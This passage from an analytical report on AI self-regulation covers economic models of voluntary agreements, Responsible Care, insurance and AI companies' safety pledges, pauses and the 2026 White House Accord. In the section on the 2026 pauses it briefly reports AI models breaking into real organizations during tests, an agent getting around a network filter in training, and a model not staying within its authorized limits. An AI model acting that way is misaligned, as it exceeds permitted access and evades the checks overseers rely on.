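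A regulation can cost companies more than a norm without protecting anyone better, because it may give them less choice of method. But a norm can also cost less because it is weaker. The company in the example would accept a norm costing up to $15 million at a 60 percent chance of regulation, but only up to $5 million at a 20 percent chance. Segerson and Miceli similarly find that voluntary agreements generally lead to more pollution control when a law is more likely.

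Segerson and Miceli (1998), in the subtitle of the later article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, ask whether such deals are good or bad news for the environment. In this example, the answer depends on what the legislature would have done. The norm secures $5 million of effort and the law would have required $25 million, but the law had only a one-in-five chance of passing, so the expected effort is the same.

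Companies can also lower *p* themselves. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive for citizens. Suppose a law would be worth $12 million to the public and the campaign would cost $8 million, for a net gain of $4 million. If the companies voluntarily provide protection worth $5 million, the law would add only $7 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The companies avoid the law, and the public is slightly better off, with $5 million of free protection instead of a $4 million net gain. This works only if the companies can't quietly withdraw the protection once the campaigners have disbanded.

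Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat. Companies reduced their releases as membership grew. This supports the model, but membership is an imperfect measure because people who join conservation groups may also boycott polluters or complain to them directly.

### When eight out of ten is enough

Suppose ten companies face the same costs, and the government will drop its plan to regulate if at least eight of them comply. Each company's best choice then depends on how many others comply.

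| Other companies that comply | Expected cost of complying | Expected cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | Up to $25 million | $15 million |
| Exactly seven | $10 million | $15 million |
| Eight or nine | $10 million | Nothing |

If eight companies already comply, the ninth can pay $10 million to join them or pay nothing and escape regulation anyway, so it stays out, and so does the tenth. Each of the eight would rather be in their position, but all eight stay because if one left, only seven would remain and the threat of regulation would return. The company that left would then face an expected cost of $15 million instead of $10 million.

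The situation is also stable if nobody complies. A company that acted alone would pay $10 million and still face the threat, so each waits for the others. West Basin's users avoided this problem by agreeing to cuts that would take effect only if enough of them signed.

The government chose the number eight in this example, but in the model in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003), the number depends on the companies' own profits. A regulator limits the industry's total emissions and will tax every company if the industry exceeds the limit. The companies that volunteer share the whole reduction equally. In the paper's example, two companies each emit 10 units and earn $100, and the regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16. A tax would leave each company with $64. If both volunteer, each earns $96. If only one does, it makes the entire cut and earns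 $84, while the other earns $100. The lone volunteer still doesn't quit, because the tax would then leave it with only $64.

With ten such companies and a limit of 80 units, four would make all the cuts. Each of the four would cut its emissions by 5 units and earn $75, while the other six would earn $100 each. If one of the four quit, the remaining three would earn about $56 each by continuing, less than under the tax, so they would quit too. The industry would meet the limit, but the cuts would cost it $100 in total, compared with $40 if all ten companies shared them equally. Dawson and Segerson prove more generally that free riding makes such an agreement more expensive but not impossible.

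They assume that the tax is certain to follow if the agreement fails, and that companies outside the agreement take little business from those inside. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. The second is reasonable for pollution, because controlling it is usually a small part of a company's costs. But a developer that waits a month to release a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the two outsiders in the ten-company example took $6 million of business from each member, complying would cost each member $16 million, which is more than the threatened tax, and the agreement would collapse.

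Real companies also differ in what a norm costs them. One that already runs the required tests pays almost nothing to join. A rule that requires developers to repair released models might cost an open-weight developer more than any likely regulation, in which case it would refuse to join even if regulation were certain. Some companies gain enough from a norm to pay for it whatever the others do. The chemical company DuPont, for example, is so large that it suffers much of the damage when its industry's reputation falls, so it may benefit from protecting that reputation even if smaller rivals contribute nothing.

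A legal duty on every company changes the ninth company's decision. Suppose a law requires all ten to follow the norm, and a company that ignores it has a 50 percent chance of paying a $30 million fine. Ignoring the norm then costs $15 million on average, however many others comply. That is more than complying costs, so all ten comply. If the chance of being caught and fined fell below one in three, ignoring the norm would again cost less than complying. The EU's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind on developers.

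A threatened law can bring every company into a voluntary agreement without being harsh. Dawson and Segerson show that if the regulation would require the same cuts from each company without taxing the remaining emissions, the only stable agreement is one that every company joins. But the companies then save nothing by volunteering, so they have no reason to do it. The savings that attract companies to a voluntary agreement also let some of them stay out of it.

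### Why an industry body may investigate too little

Members of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) may want it to police them gently. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies an SRO that tries to make its members, such as brokers, as well off as possible.

In their model, a customer gives a broker money to invest, and only the broker knows whether the return is high or low. A dishonest broker can report a high return as low and keep the difference. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten 2018) uses returns of 200 and 20, so a lie gains the broker 180. The customer can encourage honesty by paying a success fee, and the SRO can help by investigating some of the low reports and taking everything from brokers who lied. If the SRO investigates a share *q* of the low reports, a broker who is indifferent to risk needs a success fee of at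 least 180 × (1 − *q*) to tell the truth.

Without any investigations, the fee is 180, and the customer keeps 20 of the 200. The fee falls to 120 if the SRO investigates a third of the low reports, and to 60 if it investigates two-thirds. The brokers therefore earn more when their SRO investigates less, even if none of them cheats or discusses prices with a competitor. An earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), shows that control over enforcement can be worth as much to such brokers as a monopoly. It also finds that the SRO becomes stricter when customers have better alternatives, since high fees then drive more customers away.

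A government can make the SRO stricter without investigating anyone. Suppose the government wants two-thirds of the low reports checked and will do whatever the SRO leaves undone. If the SRO checks only a third, the government checks another third. The brokers then lose their high fees anyway, and some customers leave because they have to pay for the government's more expensive investigations. So the SRO does better by checking two-thirds itself. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2016) tested this prediction in a laboratory, and participants broadly behaved as predicted.

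The result depends on the government seeing how strict the SRO actually is before it decides what to do. Van Koten asked what happens if an SRO can carry out fewer investigations than it announced. The government then can't rely on the announcement, so it investigates the companies itself, which leaves the SRO no reason to investigate.

He tested this with 216 participants in Prague. In each pair, one played the SRO and the other the government, and they chose their levels of investigation at the same time. In the main version, the SRO earned 8 points and the government 6 if the government did all the investigating, compared with 11 and 13 if the SRO investigated strictly and the government did nothing. By the last few of the ten rounds, the government still did all the investigating in 75 to 85 percent of pairs. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because participants changed partners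 between rounds, whereas a real agency can remember for decades whether an SRO kept its word.

Van Koten concludes that the government should check that an SRO carries out the investigations it announces, but that this supervision can be fairly light. An agency supervising an AI forum would therefore need to inspect the forum's test records as well as approve its rulebook. The odd-eighths scandal, which happened under the SEC's supervision, shows why approving the rulebook is not enough.

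The brokerage model leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, which matters for AI safety. A cheated customer loses money and can take their business elsewhere, which puts some pressure on the SRO. The victims of an unsafe AI model may never have dealt with the company that built it, so an AI forum might face even less pressure from customers to be strict. The forum could also weaken what pressure there is. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) finds that an SRO's investigations can displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose by avoiding an agent with a bad reputation.

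### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry ran a program with almost no penalties, which makes it a useful test of whether reputation and peer pressure are enough. Its companies shared a strong motive. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry, because most of the American public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that such codes have emerged in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

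The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount, so in practice a company could have satisfied it by using less paper in its offices.

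Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox give reasons why this might have worked anyway. Executives could embarrass a laggard at a closed meeting, managers might come to see safety as part of their job, and companies could learn cheaper ways to reduce pollution from one another. It might also have failed, because a dirty company could join to hide among cleaner ones, or a member could sign the codes and then do little. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a study for an Australian research council, had already identified collective-action problems in the program.

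King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of the program's members with those of other American chemical companies, using data from its early years. A few large, relatively clean companies joined, but dirtier companies were generally more likely to be members. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than nonmembers, and there was weak evidence that they reduced them more slowly. The industry as a whole did become cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

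The program's defenders could reasonably say that it later changed. The same article quotes Terry Yosie of the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, as saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal report stating that his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program. If so, a critical study helped bring about improvements that a decade of peer pressure had not.

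### Expulsion, inspection and selection bias

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins. They used companies' pollution records to compare the membership of Responsible Care and three other trade-association programs. Programs without a real threat of expulsion tended to attract the more polluting companies in their industries. A program that did expel members was better at avoiding this. But the four programs were in different industries, so the expulsion rule was only one of many differences among them.

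Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. It compares American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and faced different kinds of government enforcement. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Promising without an explicit threat of punishment also made follow-through more likely. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

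The finding about explicit threats complicates the simple threat model. A threat may get a company to sign, but a company that signs mainly to make the threat go away has little reason to do more. Close inspection gives it a reason to keep working after it signs. The plants most in need of improvement also kept their promises least often, which is discouraging because they are the ones a safety forum would most want to change.

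Selection bias is a problem for all three studies because companies chose whether to take part. Suppose members of a program cut their emissions by 4 percent a year and nonmembers by 5 percent. The program doubled members' cuts if they would have managed only 2 percent without it, but slowed their progress if they would have managed 6 percent. Either is possible for dirty companies, which may have many easy improvements left or old plants that are expensive to clean up. Researchers can compare companies of similar size in similar lines of business, but they can't measure everything that leads a company to join.

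Inspection has a similar problem, since regulators may choose to inspect the plants they already distrust. Nonmembers may also have copied the published codes, which would make a useful program look ineffective when researchers compare members with nonmembers. Toxic emissions measure only part of what Responsible Care was meant to improve, which also included transport, emergency planning and workers' safety.

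King and Lenox's finding about which companies joined is more reliable than their finding about what membership achieved, because the first measures selection directly. A customer or regulator in the early 1990s who took membership as a sign of a clean company would often have been wrong. An AI forum that accepted any company willing to sign its standards could give outsiders the same false assurance.

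### Insurance as another source of pressure

An insurer can press a company to be careful without waiting for a legislature to act. A company that may cause more damage than it can pay for has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It would not spend $200 million a year on safeguards that removed the risk, even though society as a whole would be much better off if it did.

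If the law required this developer to insure itself for the full amount, an insurer that understood the risk would charge it at least $500 million a year without the safeguards and much less with them. The $200 million would then be a good investment. The insurer also loses money if it overlooks a dangerous practice, whereas an SRO run for its members may profit from ignoring one.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers can charge riskier customers more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that don't follow a safety standard. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Insurers could give companies a strong reason to follow a forum's norms, as the nuclear utilities' insurer did by using INPO's ratings to set premiums.

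Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout says insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and sometimes they don't. Insurers have charged too little to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to fill in checklists or hide information to avoid liability.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Those people cannot punish the company as customers already do when its product fails them. He proposes that the law require a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover them. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it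 alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he also says such an arrangement is unlikely to appear without a law.

A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, and developers could not shop around for a more lenient one. A mutual, owned by the developers it insures, might still be tempted to go easy on them, like the brokers' SRO. But its owners would have more reason to be strict, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. That reason does not apply to damage above the policy's limit, and few insurers could pay a $50 billion claim.

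Insurers may also struggle to set a premium when there is little history of claims. The $500 million premium in the example is based on a known 1 percent chance of disaster. If the insurer guesses 0.1 percent, the premium falls to $50 million and the developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguards. Insurance also depends on public authority, because a developer that courts would never hold liable has nothing to insure against. A legislature that found safety rules too difficult to write might still be able to require insurance, but it would have to decide how much and for which risks.

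### Four conditions

The models and the evidence suggest four conditions for an industry forum to succeed when a public body enforces its norms. An observer can check each one without waiting to see whether the agreement prevents an accident.

| Condition | How to test it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Credible backstop** | The expected cost of regulation is higher than the cost of the norm, and the public body has the staff and legal power to act | Companies accept only weak norms, and leave when the political risk fades |
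| **Observable conduct** | Independent inspectors can usually tell a company that complies from one that only claims to | Poor performers join for the reputation and do little |
| **Few outsiders** | Companies outside the agreement have a small share of the market, and it isn't growing | Members lose business to outsiders until complying costs more than the threat |
| **Graduated sanctions** | The forum's records show small penalties for first breaches and larger ones for repeated breaches | Expulsion is the only penalty, and the forum avoids using it |

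A credible backstop has the broadest support. It appears in every version of the threat model, and in the Peach Bottom case a private body made little progress until a public one acted. The backstop has to remain available after the companies agree. If the government drops its plan to regulate and cannot revive it, *p* falls to zero and the companies can stop complying. A standing agency is therefore a better backstop than a bill that will expire, even if the bill is stricter. Short and Toffel's results suggest the agency should also inspect regularly so it doesn't depend on explicit threats.

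The ten-company example shows roughly how observable conduct has to be. One of the eight members could save $10 million by pretending to comply. If someone exposes that company, the government again counts only seven members, and the threat of regulation returns at an expected cost to the company of $15 million. Pretending is therefore the better choice unless the chance of exposure is at least two in three, which is a demanding requirement for a safety test inside a private company. A separate fine would lower the required chance, because a company caught cheating would pay it on top of its share of the expected cost of regulation.

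The number of outsiders matters less than how much business they can take from members. Many tiny nonmembers may be harmless, as the small pumpers in West Basin mostly were, but a large competitor can undo an agreement among all the others. The best early warning is probably a steady fall in members' market share after they start complying. If that happens, they will ask for a weaker norm or for a law that also binds the outsiders.

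Graduated sanctions have the least direct evidence here, but the example shows why a forum needs penalties short of expulsion. If exactly eight companies comply and seven of them expel the eighth for cheating, the threat returns for all of them. Expulsion would cost each of the seven an expected $15 million, so they will probably overlook the breach, and the cheater knows it. A $2 million fine or an extra inspection punishes the cheater without breaking up the group. The forum can impose a small fine only if members have agreed in advance to pay. A company that refuses can still leave, so the public body has to be ready to take over if that happens.

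## Whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments

Since 2023, AI companies have made governments a series of safety promises that no authority could enforce. Their record is the best evidence of how a forum's members might behave before a public body enforces the forum's norms. This record is hard to interpret because outsiders can see what a company publishes much more easily than what it does.

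### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect them from theft, and report the models' capabilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies all intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

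In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

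The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 questions. Apple did worst with 13 percent, or four questions, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average score as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The abstract seems to be right, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points and Amazon and Google can have earned only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

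A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses against thieves. A zero for security could mean that a company was careless or that it kept its defenses secret. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produced either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

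The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership directly helped them score on one question, about exchanging information on risks. But the members are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write the documents that earned points. As with Responsible Care, it is hard to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't.

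The researchers also could not tell which practices the companies would have adopted without the pledge. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments under a new president. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. This shows that a promise to one administration gives the next little leverage over the companies, although failing to reaffirm a commitment is not the same as withdrawing it.

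### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed the Seoul summit commitments, sixteen at first and later twenty, made a stronger promise. Each would decide what level of risk it considered intolerable and, if it could not bring a model's risks below that level, would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

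The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, and twelve of the twenty signatories had kept it by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, named six that had published nothing, including Mistral, Inflection AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Publishing a framework required no scientific breakthrough, and the commitments included no penalty for failing to do it.

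*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Companies did worst at identifying risks, where the median was 16 percent. Most had almost no process for discovering dangers that nobody had listed in advance.

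These grades are harsh for a young industry. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, which is a more achievable target. A forum could start negotiations from that target, because no member could easily call a practice impossible when a competitor had already committed to it.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company might do more or less than it wrote down. Their most important finding for enforcement is that companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. An investigator would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. Several companies also measured their models' risks relative to those of competitors' models. If every company allows itself whatever risk its rivals accept, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

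### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring what companies do. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, including safety test results, incident records, and companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators.

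Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale that goes up to 4.3), and Mistral last with an F (0.33). The average of the nine scores is about 1.3, roughly a D+. The companies did worst on "existential safety", where none got above a D+. This category covers their plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity.

The grades reflect how safe the experts considered each company's practices, not whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek, for example, got an F but had published no safety framework to violate. Companies also score higher on a few indicators if they cooperate with the institute, by answering its survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organized. These probably changed the grades very little, since there are 37 indicators.

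The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is a fair description of the US federal government, but less so of the EU, which already had a law and was about to start enforcing it.

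### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of these frameworks, required stricter safeguards at each higher level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

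Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that requirement. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but says the goals are not "hard commitments". It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

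Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- **Politics.** The company had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act. Instead, the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.
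- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A RAND report had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also reported some successes. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that the policy required, and it applied safeguards even when unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold.

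Critics thought Anthropic was excusing itself from a promise that had become inconvenient. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on its own judgment that a model's benefits exceeded its risks. Another critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance and that he should hold the company to it.

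*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post he was answering, defends the change. Its author, apparently an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author also concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

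Both accounts can be true, since the text allowed revision and employees described the policy as binding. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest. Strictly speaking, this did not break the pledge, but the difference is small for a rival or regulator who had relied on it. The unclear thresholds are also a problem for any forum, because if a developer cannot tell whether its own model has crossed one, an outside inspector probably cannot either.

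Anthropic had promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did, whereas West Basin's water users had a condition that protected them from cutting back alone. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause with a similar condition. Several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

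### The pauses of 2026

Although Anthropic had dropped its pledge six months earlier, it suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on August 31. A month before that, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests.

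OpenAI paused more of its work, and did so more often. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On August 18, after the attack on Hugging Face, it said it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September one of its agents got around a network filter during training, and OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

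These decisions were probably expensive. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The two-developer example predicts that neither company would wait, so it is clearly incomplete.

A company may keep a safety commitment partly because it wants a model that works. A developer whose model breaks into other people's computers faces lawsuits and investigations, and customers may be afraid to use its product. Pausing to fix the model is a bit like recalling a car with bad brakes. The incentive is weaker for harm that nobody could trace to the model, such as help with a weapon that someone builds years later.

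Most of the restraint also came after something had gone wrong. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The August 7 pause is the best counterexample, because OpenAI was responding to a level it had defined in advance. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached this level, and two days later it began releasing the model, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The framework seems to have changed how OpenAI released Astra, and perhaps when, but it did not prevent the release.

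Outside pressure is another possible explanation. Members of Congress and federal officials were investigating the companies during the same weeks, and the threat model predicts more voluntary effort when regulation looks more likely. It is hard to say how much each motive contributed.

The pauses show that developers will sometimes accept costly delays that nobody ordered. They are weaker evidence that developers would follow a common norm, since each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. They also complicate the criticism of Anthropic's revision, because the company paused though no pledge required it to. However, it stopped far less than the old policy could have required.

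### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though no authority can formally enforce it.

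The signatories agreed to four layers of control. On December 3 they met with the administration's AI task force, which announced the first deadlines, according to CNA.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor its models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
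| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| **External auditor** | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes what they reveal | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public verification. The accord improves on the 2023 pledges in the first two respects. It gives companies a specific task, hiring an auditor by January 1, whereas the 2023 pledges left unclear exactly what "advancing privacy" required. Its signatories are also a smaller and more similar group than the 16 companies of 2023, which ranged from OpenAI to the software company Adobe.

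The accord is much less precise about what the auditor should look for. It doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories are to work out standards at regular meetings, which overlaps with SAFA's planned task. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor for a narrow assignment.

Public verification is the weakest part of the accord. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers include no duty to publish the findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires someone to be able to see what an organization does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. Under the accord, the board committee does all of this. A committee of independent directors may take the job seriously, but it answers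 to shareholders, who might prefer an earlier release.

The signatories and some in the administration disagree about what comes next. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same elements.

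Two international texts followed. In the Paris call of November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that enforcement remains unclear. Under the Dumfries House principles of December, which are even more general, developers and the companies that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National.

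### When a broken promise is illegal

A company can get into legal trouble over a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency has to prove only that a company's safety practices differed from what it told people, not that the practices were bad.

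The FTC has used its power to act against deceptive companies mostly when they broke promises about privacy. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 without paying a fine, but accepted an order not to mislead its users again. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so the large penalty came seven years after the first settlement, and an AI developer could release many models in that time.

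If a signatory of the accord announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls, when the auditor had seen only half of them, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The case would be harder if the company hired no auditor and openly admitted it, because the FTC would have to argue that customers had relied on the original promise, and that a one-page agreement with the president was the kind of claim that influences what they buy.

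An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that Chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts says the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. It is not publicly known whether the investigation covers the companies' safety pledges.

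The FTC can also act against an unfair practice when a company has broken no promise. It must then show that the practice causes substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this rule against a hotel chain whose poor computer security had exposed guests' data to hackers. The rule applies less clearly to the July attack, because the direct victim was another company, Hugging Face.

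The companies with the most detailed commitments run the greatest legal risk, as they do under California's SB 53. A company can reduce that risk by announcing a policy change, as Anthropic did in February. The FTC has objected when companies applied a weaker privacy policy to data they had already collected, but a safety policy for future models has no obvious equivalent to that data.

Enforcement depends largely on how willing the agency is to act. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which is studying how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. That role could help him coordinate cases. But he would be enforcing promises on behalf of an administration that has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and a tough case against a signatory would suggest that self-policing had failed.

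Even if the FTC wins, its order has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to have reasonable data security, because the order did not explain what the laboratory had to do. The accord's promise of "robust internal controls" would be just as hard to turn into an order. The standards the signatories have agreed to develop could supply the missing detail if they are precise enough for an investigator to tell when a company has ignored them.

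## How companies differ from municipalities as participants

West Basin's association included cities as well as private water companies, oil companies and farms. Cities have elected leaders, rarely disappear and don't sell rival products, so a forum that worked with cities as members might not work for competing AI companies. The basins offer some evidence on this question, because public and private users bargained there over the same water in the same court. Neither the groundwater studies nor the court decisions were about AI developers, so applying them to AI is inference.

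### The city that refused to sign

The city of Hawthorne was one of the two holdouts that appealed the West Basin judgment. It had run its own water system since 1922 and took all its water from the basin. Its population roughly doubled in the 1950s. It signed neither the interim agreement nor the final settlement. According to the California Court of Appeal's *California Water Service Co. v. Edward Sidebotham & Son* (1964), the city had notice of all the proceedings but did not appear at the 1961 trial.

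The judgment gave Hawthorne 1,882 acre-feet a year, slightly more than the 1,846 it had claimed in its answer to the original complaint. But the city had used as much as 3,170 acre-feet in 1954–55, and on appeal it asked for that amount.

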